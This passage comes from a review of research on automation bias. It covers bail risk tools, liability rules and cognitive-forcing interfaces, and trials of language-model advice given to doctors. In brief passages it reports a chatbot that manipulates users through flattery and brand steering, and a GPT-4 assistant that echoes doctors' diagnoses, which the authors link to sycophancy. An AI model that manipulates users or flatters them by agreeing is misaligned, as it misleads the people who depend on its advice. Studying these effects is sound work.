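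At the line between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, so the gap there shows how large the effect of the labels could be. That gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation alone at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since only 16% of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, that is an increase of roughly 30–40%.

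Another check uses people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. The recommendation came from legislators, so some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the law. Overriding it also took a little effort, and in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, even a little extra work discouraged people from correcting errors. Albright offers anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail later committed a lethal crime. The prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did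 not fit the risk assessment.

Evidence from elections supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan contests became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of misconduct barely changed. Fear of defying the software would explain this, but so would a simpler fear of any bad release, because a judge facing an election has more to lose by releasing a dangerous defendant, whatever the software recommends.

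### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Albright's measure of judges' leniency does not show whether they made fewer mistakes. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer to showing this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. In a randomly chosen half, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's criminal history and age to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula combined the scores with other information, including the county's tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit.

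Because the researchers calculated a recommendation for every case, they could also see how often judges agreed with recommendations they had not received.

| | Judge not shown the assessment | Judge shown the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when it recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Agreed when it recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Agreed overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

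Seeing the assessment raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 points. Judges moved towards both harsh and lenient recommendations, as the example with C and L would predict. The two shifts cancelled out, so judges set cash bail about as often as before. Unlike in Kentucky, judges saw the scores and the recommendation together, so the shift could equally come from the information in the scores.

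The researchers couldn't count errors directly, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. They could still compare the two groups, because random assignment should give each about the same share of people who would misbehave. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of every 100 defendants, judges without the assessment release 10 who misbehave and 60 who don't, while judges with it release 8 who misbehave and 57 who don't. The judges with the assessment make two fewer bad releases but set cash bail needlessly for three more people, so they make one more error per 100 defendants, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

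Measured this way, the assessment made no significant difference to accuracy, and judges who saw it were no better at choosing when to override it. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a large language model would also have done worse than the judges. They present the results as an illustration of their method until the full data are ready. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise found little overall effect on decisions and suggested that the recommendations might be needlessly severe.

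### Are judges right to override?

The Wisconsin judges did better than the software they often ignored. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found nearly the opposite among the judges they studied. 90% of those judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. Albright cites an earlier version of the work in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. That could be a lapse of judgement or a sensible response to public scrutiny that week.

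The two studies covered different places and software, and they may also have compared judges with different things. A score can rank defendants well and still produce bad recommendations if a county sets the threshold for harsh ones too low. Dane County's recommendations were harsher than its judges' decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a needless demand for cash bail as an error just as serious as a bad release. By that standard, a low threshold makes even a good score look bad. A county that valued safety more highly could prefer the software based on the same decisions.

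Researchers also disagree about how much recommendations change judges' decisions. Albright found a large effect in Kentucky, but a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms there and in Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. These findings can both be true. If most of the defendants whom judges newly released without payment would otherwise have paid and gone home, bail would become more lenient with little change in incarceration. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Kentucky may be an exception because its legislators asked for a big shift toward leniency, where a recommendation could protect judges from blame they would otherwise risk. A judge who follows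 a harsh recommendation was already fairly safe from blame.

### Who should pay when advice causes harm

Outside the courtroom, lawmakers can decide directly how much of the cost of an error falls on the person who used the software. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) model how lawmakers should set that share in their working paper *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*. In the model, a manufacturer decides how accurate to make a program and what to charge for it. A doctor, for example, buys the program and receives a prediction about whether a patient has cancer. She then decides whether to make the effort to work out if this patient would benefit from treatment. A wrong treatment decision harms the patient.

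In an invented example, a more accurate program would prevent harm worth 6 per patient and cost the manufacturer 3 to provide. Careful thought by the doctor would prevent harm worth another 10 and take effort worth 3, so both are worth doing.

Under strict liability, a person pays for harm no matter how careful they were. If the doctor is strictly liable and judges the program correctly, she thinks carefully to save herself 10 and is willing to pay up to 6 more for the better program. The manufacturer would have to spend only 3 to provide it, so it does. But if she overrates the basic program and believes the better one would save her only 1, she will pay only 1 more for it, and the manufacturer won't provide it.

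If the manufacturer is strictly liable, he will fix the program, because spending 3 saves him 6. But the doctor then has no reason to spend 3 to prevent harm that the manufacturer will pay for, which is moral hazard.

Lawmakers could divide liability between the doctor and the manufacturer. If the doctor bears a share s of the harm, she thinks carefully when 10s is greater than 3, so her share has to exceed 30%. The manufacturer saves 6(1 − s) in damages and can charge s more for the better program, so he provides it when 6 − 5s is greater than 3, which requires her share to be below 60%. Any share between 30% and 60% therefore gives both of them enough reason to act. But if careful thought prevented harm worth only 4, her share would have to exceed 75%, and no split would motivate both.

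A negligence rule avoids this conflict. The manufacturer pays for an error only if the program falls below a required standard of accuracy, and otherwise the doctor pays. The manufacturer meets the standard to escape liability, so the doctor bears the full cost of an error and has a strong incentive to think carefully. Obidzinski and Oytana find that this generally gives the best possible outcome where lawmakers can use it. To apply the rule, a court must measure how accurate a program is and know how accurate it should be. No equivalent rule exists for the doctor, because a court cannot observe how hard she thought.

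In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (2025), Obidzinski and Oytana present a revised model and are more guarded about moving liability to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can invest too much in accuracy if buyers overrate the benefit of extra accuracy, and too little if they underrate it. Giving the manufacturer a larger share of liability usually brings accuracy closer to the ideal, but it makes users try harder only under certain conditions. They also note that the EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025, after extending its product liability rules to software the previous October. Their conclusions are theoretical and depend on how much users actually overrate the software they buy.

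### Feeling responsible for a crash

People may take more care when they feel responsible, as well as when voters or a court could blame them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether that feeling fades when software narrows a person's choices. They recruited 280 people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone, and analysed 274 of them after cleaning the data. Each participant watched ten videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions and, depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had a failure to judge.

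Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six actions. Those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also felt they had less influence over the outcome and knew less about the situation. These responses don't look like excuses, because the participants did have less control. They could refuse the last remaining action, but refusing would not have saved the drone, and participants across the experiment refused in fewer than 2% of decisions.

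The responsibility participants assigned to the developer did not vary with the number of choices. The finding for the AI is less clear because the abstract reports no change, but the detailed results show a difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

Participants still felt responsible when software left them only two of six actions. A judge who can override a recommendation with a few words has at least as much choice, so she may feel as responsible as before while expecting others to blame her less. We cannot tell from the experiment whether she would take as much care. It measured feelings after a simulated crash with no real consequences, and most participants probably had little experience of flying drones.

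Removing unsafe actions also did less for accuracy than one might expect. Participants left with one action made the right choice more often than the others, but those with two did no better than those with six, perhaps because participants could already spot the worst options themselves. Since performance improved only when there was nothing left to decide, Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases.

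## Interfaces that make users think before they accept advice

Pay, blame and liability change what people gain by thinking about a case. Designers can also change the interface so that users have a chance to think before they can accept advice. This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where doctors may have to pause or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

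Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI interfaces. Experiments had repeatedly shown that people followed an AI's bad advice even when it explained its reasons, although other researchers had hoped the explanations would help people spot it. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely study an explanation and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence, which improves simply because an explanation is present.

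### Three ways to slow people down

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then had to choose a replacement from another list, aiming for one low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity of flavour. In a quarter of the meals, the researchers made the AI miss the main source of carbohydrate. For example, it might overlook the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

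Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** The suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button. The researchers expected people to take more notice of an explanation they had asked for.
- **Update:** The participant chose both ingredients alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer. The researchers hoped that a disagreement would make people curious about the AI's reasons.
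- **Wait:** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. By then, the participant might have formed a view to test it against.

Each of the 199 participants used two randomly assigned interfaces, with twelve scored meals on each. The table combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
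|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

Interfaces that forced users to think cut over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people using these interfaces chose the right ingredient for only 27% of meals, compared with 49% for people without any AI, so the interfaces undid less than half the damage from the AI's bad advice. For the whole swap, the fall in over-reliance was small enough to be due to chance.

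Overall accuracy barely changed, probably because forcing helped people when the advice was wrong but hurt them almost as much when it was good. People who saw the advice at once were right in 56% of all meals and in 8% of those with wrong advice, so they must have been right in about 72% of those with good advice (0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 8 = 56). The same calculation for forcing gives 67%. Forcing therefore gained 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lost roughly 5 on the rest.

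Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their main evidence is that people who trusted and liked their interface less did better when the AI was wrong. This could also mean that sceptical people catch more errors.

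They also compared people by "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys hard thinking. In the half who scored higher, forcing cut over-reliance on the ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is thin, because when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients almost as much in the lower half (17 points) as in the higher half (21 points). The groups differed more clearly in their ratings. The higher half trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the lower half showed no such drop.

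### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), gives a different account of why explanations fail. Like the models of pay described earlier, it assumes that people check only when the benefit outweighs the effort. They argue that the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much effort to check as doing the task itself. If so, people had little reason to use them.

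Suppose a right answer to a maze is worth 10 points and the AI finds the right exit 80% of the time, so accepting its answer is worth 8 points on average. Suppose also that anyone who solves the maze or checks the AI's explanation gets the right answer. If the maze is easy, solving it and checking the explanation each take effort worth 1 point. Either is then worth 9 points, more than accepting the AI's answer, so a rational person catches the AI's errors with or without an explanation.

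If the reward for solving a maze is worth 10 and a hard maze takes effort worth 4, solving it has a net value of only 6. Without an explanation, the person accepts the AI's answer. If she gets an explanation that takes effort worth 1 to check, she checks it, for a net value of 9, and catches the errors. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the maze takes to solve makes no difference. A large enough reward would also lead her to solve the hard maze herself, as in Holstein and colleagues' model.

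Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in harder mazes but made no difference in easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and higher pay for right answers also reduced it. In the last study, participants valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

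This account is more useful to a designer than a general claim that people are lazy, because it predicts when an explanation will work. It also fits the meal experiment, where checking the AI's list against the photograph was hardly easier than judging the meal. Most of those participants had little to gain from the effort anyway, since they earned $2.50 and only the best performer in each of three batches got a $3 bonus. But mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because anyone can check a route by tracing it, whereas a doctor can't confirm a diagnosis just by reading the reasons for it.

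Vasconcelos and colleagues see forcing as another way to change how much extra time or effort it takes to think a problem through. Someone who has to answer before seeing the advice has already made the effort to solve the problem. For someone who has to wait 30 seconds, thinking during the wait takes no extra time, though she may do something else instead. The researchers also point out that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice, which matches the estimated fall from 72% to 67%.

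A later attempt to combine forcing with explanation supports their account. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation, so that they would have to think about the problem to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people tried to find the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Their account would predict this, because leaving out part of an explanation makes it harder to check.

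### Which explanations help radiologists

The way a language model presents its advice may matter to experts too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with at least one scan and a short description. One group worked unaided. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

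| | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first answer right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working unaided | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. More of the gain probably came from the AI being right more often, or from radiologists accepting more of its correct advice.

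Two other analyses by the same researchers leave this open. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect, but this excluded cases where the advice could have made the most difference. When they kept every case and adjusted for whether the AI was right, step-by-step explanations still did better. The figures for wrong advice also come from at most seven cases per group, and the cases sometimes differed between groups.

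The ranked list did badly. Radiologists who saw it usually followed its first entry, even when that entry was wrong. This is surprising because doctors consider several possible diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too soon, and asking people to rule out an alternative is a standard form of cognitive forcing. Perhaps reading a ready-made list relieves doctors of the work of thinking of their own alternatives.

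### Later trials of forcing

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on a newer kind of advice, the plan a language model makes before writing a document. They asked 214 people to review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step.

After a first look at the draft, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. Another group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers recorded whether each participant's feedback mentioned the error.

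People who answered the assumptions question over-relied least, and those who answered the what-if question over-relied most. The difference between them was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. This suggests that the assumptions question is better than the what-if question, but doesn't show that either is better than asking no question. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, however.

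A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It found that the odds of accurate feedback after the assumptions question were less than half those in the control group (odds ratio 0.45). But this analysis ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. It also implies that the tasks with planted errors were easier to judge, when the raw results show they were harder. The statistical model may have been predicting inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, which would explain both reversals. If so, the question roughly halved the odds of a mistake, which would be good evidence for forcing. As published, the two analyses conflict, so the trial is weak evidence either way.

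*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found no clear added benefit from making users write a reply to a warning. The software it tested monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without warnings, participants followed its steering 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from the reply.

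Vejandla and colleagues (2026, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues) found a clearer negative result when 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with biased AI advice. Three forcing designs did not reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

One reason may be that thinking longer helps only if the error is visible. In the meal experiment, a participant who looked again could see the rice. But bias against a group of patients shows up across many cases, so a person looking at one patient may have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

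Removing the recommendation may work better against biased advice, and it requires no extra effort from the user. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental-health crises. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it gave a descriptive flag instead, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI.

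### Machines that question or contradict

Some people follow a machine without looking at the evidence against it, and others see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that the second group trusts the machine too much, and they discuss two tools that might help.

A reflection machine asks the user questions about a recommendation. It might ask a doctor why the software made that recommendation, point out that the patient is unusual, or ask her to consider a less likely diagnosis. A defeater gives her a reason to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind it, for example by warning that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood results more typical of condition B when the software has diagnosed condition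 A.

One objection to reflection machines is that the doctor may start deferring to them instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a question gives her no answer to accept. This reply is only partly convincing, because a question about one organ still steers her attention away from the others. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that users may come to treat compulsory questions as a formality, and suggest varying the questions and making them respond to what the user says. They also acknowledge that reflection takes time, which rules it out for decisions made in seconds, and that too many defeaters could overload people or teach them to ignore the warnings.

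If the software can find the evidence for condition B that a rebutting defeater needs, its designers could usually have used that evidence to improve the original diagnosis. A defeater therefore seems most useful when it draws on something the original program never reads, such as older notes in the patient's record.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case and report no trial of either tool. They cite research suggesting that reflection prompts can improve critical thinking, but this does not show that people make fewer errors. The closest evidence comes from similar devices. Ghosh and colleagues tested questions that work much like a simple reflection machine, with inconclusive results. The plain warning in *AI Watchdog* resembles an undercutting defeater and changed people's choices, though only in one small experiment.

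### When friction pays for itself

Forcing users to think takes time in every case but helps only when the advice is wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. If w is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing improves overall accuracy when 19w > 5(1 − w), or roughly when more than 21% of the advice is wrong. The AI in the experiment was wrong 25% of the time, so forcing raised overall accuracy by only about one point.

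Most employers would want better software than that. Software that was wrong in 5% of cases would make 50 errors in a thousand. If the same effects applied, forcing would prevent 9 or 10 bad decisions but cause 47 or 48 new ones, and a 30-second wait per case would add more than eight hours of work. Forcing would still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did far more than five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, as might be true of a fatal dose. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from laypeople doing an unfamiliar task, and experts might lose less.

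Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose the software could pick out 100 of the thousand cases, containing 40 of the 50 errors. Forcing users to think in only those cases would prevent 7 or 8 bad decisions, cause 3, and add 50 minutes of work. This works only if the software is usually unsure when it is wrong, because users would still see its confident mistakes without being made to pause.

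Friction may also work less well as people get used to it. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the writing experiment about an hour, but a pharmacist might see the same prompt for years. *Who Does What?* (2026), an article on the roles people give language models, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

A stricter version of the update design would have people complete a rubric before they see the AI's advice, but none of these trials tested this. Completing a rubric would take longer than giving a single unaided answer, so it would have to prevent more errors to be worthwhile. It might, because a rubric lists what to look for, unlike a 30-second wait.

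## Doctors using language models: training, warnings and the order of advice

Extra steps take up a doctor's time in every case, so a hospital might prefer to train its staff once and trust them to question a chatbot's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour training course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers.

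Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written vignettes. They could look things up as usual and open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

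For each patient, doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers with a rubric.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
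| Most likely diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

Some accounts of the trial quote the two overall scores, which are 11.6 points apart, and others quote a difference of 14.0 points, which is adjusted for other differences between the groups. If the doctors who saw the errors happened to be slightly better diagnosticians, for example, the raw gap would understate the harm. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the uncertainty is larger than the 2.4-point discrepancy between the two figures.

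The scores appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, they did so by about 28 points per case.

The size of the gap also depends on how the rubric weights each answer. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, April 2025), an early registration of the trial, gave at most 2 points for the most likely diagnosis. A later version, reproduced by the website Syfrah (2025), gave 18 points for it and 1 point for most other items. But doctors who saw the errors also did worse on the most likely diagnosis alone, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the weights.

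The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of training can still be misled by wrong advice. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. It also doesn't show whether the answer form helped, because every participant used it. The form structured doctors' thinking by requiring them to write down the evidence against each diagnosis, but they still made errors.

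### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Wrong information can mislead doctors whatever its source. A colleague's mistaken note may also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, but that isn't automation bias. Qazi and colleagues compared right and wrong advice from the same chatbot, so their result combines the effect of bad information with the effect of any extra trust that doctors place in a machine.

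To separate the two, researchers would need two more groups of doctors who believed a colleague had written the text. One group would receive the same text, errors included, and the other would receive the error-free version. Suppose, with invented figures, that errors lower scores by 28 points when doctors think ChatGPT made them and by 20 points when they think a colleague did. Only the 8-point difference would then come from the machine label. If the loss were 28 points in both cases, the trial would show no special effect of automation.

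Even then, the researchers would have to tell doctors that the colleague and the chatbot were equally reliable. If doctors believed the colleague was right more often, they would have good reason to give her advice more weight, so equal losses could hide some excess trust in the chatbot.

Adding a group with no advice would allow the harm from wrong advice to be measured separately from the benefit of right advice. If doctors scored 75% without advice, 90% with right advice and 62% with wrong advice, then 15 points of the 28-point gap between the advised groups would be the benefit of right advice and 13 would be the harm from wrong advice.

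A wrong diagnosis harms the patient either way, but the choice of remedy depends on whether doctors trust AI too much in particular or trust any confident text, including a colleague's note. If they trust any confident text, warnings about AI would miss much of the problem, and hospitals should teach doctors to check every source. Language models could plausibly make automation bias worse because they write so fluently, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

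### A traffic light for advice

Training teaches doctors to be careful in general. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi and the same team then tested a nudge that signals when to be careful. They gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six vignettes, and only one group saw the nudge.

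The nudge had two parts. At the top of the advice panel, doctors saw how often ChatGPT was right on standard medical datasets. This figure, the accuracy anchor, was meant to remind them that it makes mistakes. Below it, next to the recommendation, was a percentage and a coloured light. To set the light, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers took the average. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry for the nudge trial gives the rules:

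- **Red:** The average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets.
- **Orange:** The average was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green:** All three models were 100% confident. Doctors still saw a standard safety warning.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets was 80%. Ratings of 90%, 75% and 60% average 75%, so the light would be red. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% average 95%, so it would be orange. A single rating of 99% would prevent a green light, which limits how often doctors are reassured.

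Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average combines sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether the nudge made doctors more discerning or just more suspicious. If the nudge had no effect where the advice was sound, it must have raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was flawed. If it lowered scores by 5 points on sound advice, it must have raised them by about 20 on flawed advice. The difference matters to an employer because advice in practice is wrong much less than half the time. In the second case, the nudge would lower average scores whenever less than a fifth of the advice was wrong.

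The result also needs repeating. According to Syfrah's copy of the registration (2026), the team planned to recruit 50 doctors, but they ended up with 72. A larger sample usually helps, but adding participants because early results look promising makes a chance finding more likely.

Because doctors saw the anchor and the light together, the trial doesn't show which of them helped. The light seems more likely, because the anchor was the same for every case and so couldn't help a doctor tell good advice from bad. The anchor was also misleading if ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets was well above 50%, since half the recommendations in the trial contained errors.

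### When the signal is wrong

A confidence signal can reduce errors overall while making some of them harder to catch. In an invented example, doctors would catch 40 of 100 wrong recommendations without a signal. With one, they catch 60% of the errors marked with a red light but only 10% of the rest, because the absence of a red light reassures them. If the software marks 80 of the errors, doctors catch 48 of those and 2 of the others, or 50 in total. If it marks only 40, they catch 24 and 6, or 30 in total, which is fewer than without a signal. The software has to mark more than 60 of the 100 errors for the signal to increase the number doctors catch.

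The trial was probably an easy test of the signal. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so a model that could diagnose the patient correctly had a good chance of detecting them. ChatGPT's own mistakes may occur in cases that are hard for language models in general, so the other models could miss them too. One of the three ratings also came from GPT-5.1, which is made by OpenAI, as ChatGPT is, so that rating was hardly independent.

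A study of citations gives some idea of what false reassurance can do. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After judging whether each citation supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

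CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. But their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the advice.

| | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
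| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it, or the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Even so, checking the sources, as careful users are supposed to do, often failed to protect these physicians from wrong answers.

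These physicians had also written down an answer before they saw any advice, which is the same kind of cognitive forcing as the update design in the meal experiment. Their answers were right, but many of the physicians still abandoned them after seeing the advice.

### Who should give an opinion first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, directly compared the two possible orders of advice. They gave 70 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour to work on up to six vignettes. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician rather than simply answer questions.

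In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the vignette into the AI and saw its analysis before giving their own. In the doctor-first group, 43 doctors wrote an answer using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted it into the AI with the vignette and could revise it after seeing the response. In both groups, the AI could produce a summary comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's, showing where they disagreed and criticising each diagnosis.

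Two physicians scored the answers with a 19-point rubric, without knowing who had written them. Doctors in the AI-first group averaged 85% and those in the doctor-first group 82%. Before getting help from the AI, the doctor-first group had averaged 75% using ordinary references. Doctors scored higher with the AI in either order, but the 3-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance. The trial had enough cases to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller advantage for either order.

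The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most. The difference was statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 16 points. In the doctor-first group, seeing the AI's response raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

The doctor-first order didn't give two independent opinions, because the AI received the doctor's answer along with the vignette. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering that answer, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of 29 doctor-first cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the researchers compared doctors' answers with lists the AI had produced without seeing any answer, in 29 AI-first cases, all three diagnoses matched only 3%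 of the time.

Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. A doctor who has missed the right diagnosis needs a second opinion that differs from hers, and she is less likely to get it from software that has read her answer. Agreement may also make her overconfident. Designers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's, and showing it to her only after she has answered. Everett and colleagues didn't test that design, so their trial doesn't show whether the order itself matters.

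The study also does not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The AI alone averaged 87%, so almost anything that moved doctors closer to its answers would raise their scores. Going second could still help a doctor notice a bad recommendation, but testing this would require planted errors like those in Qazi and colleagues' trials.

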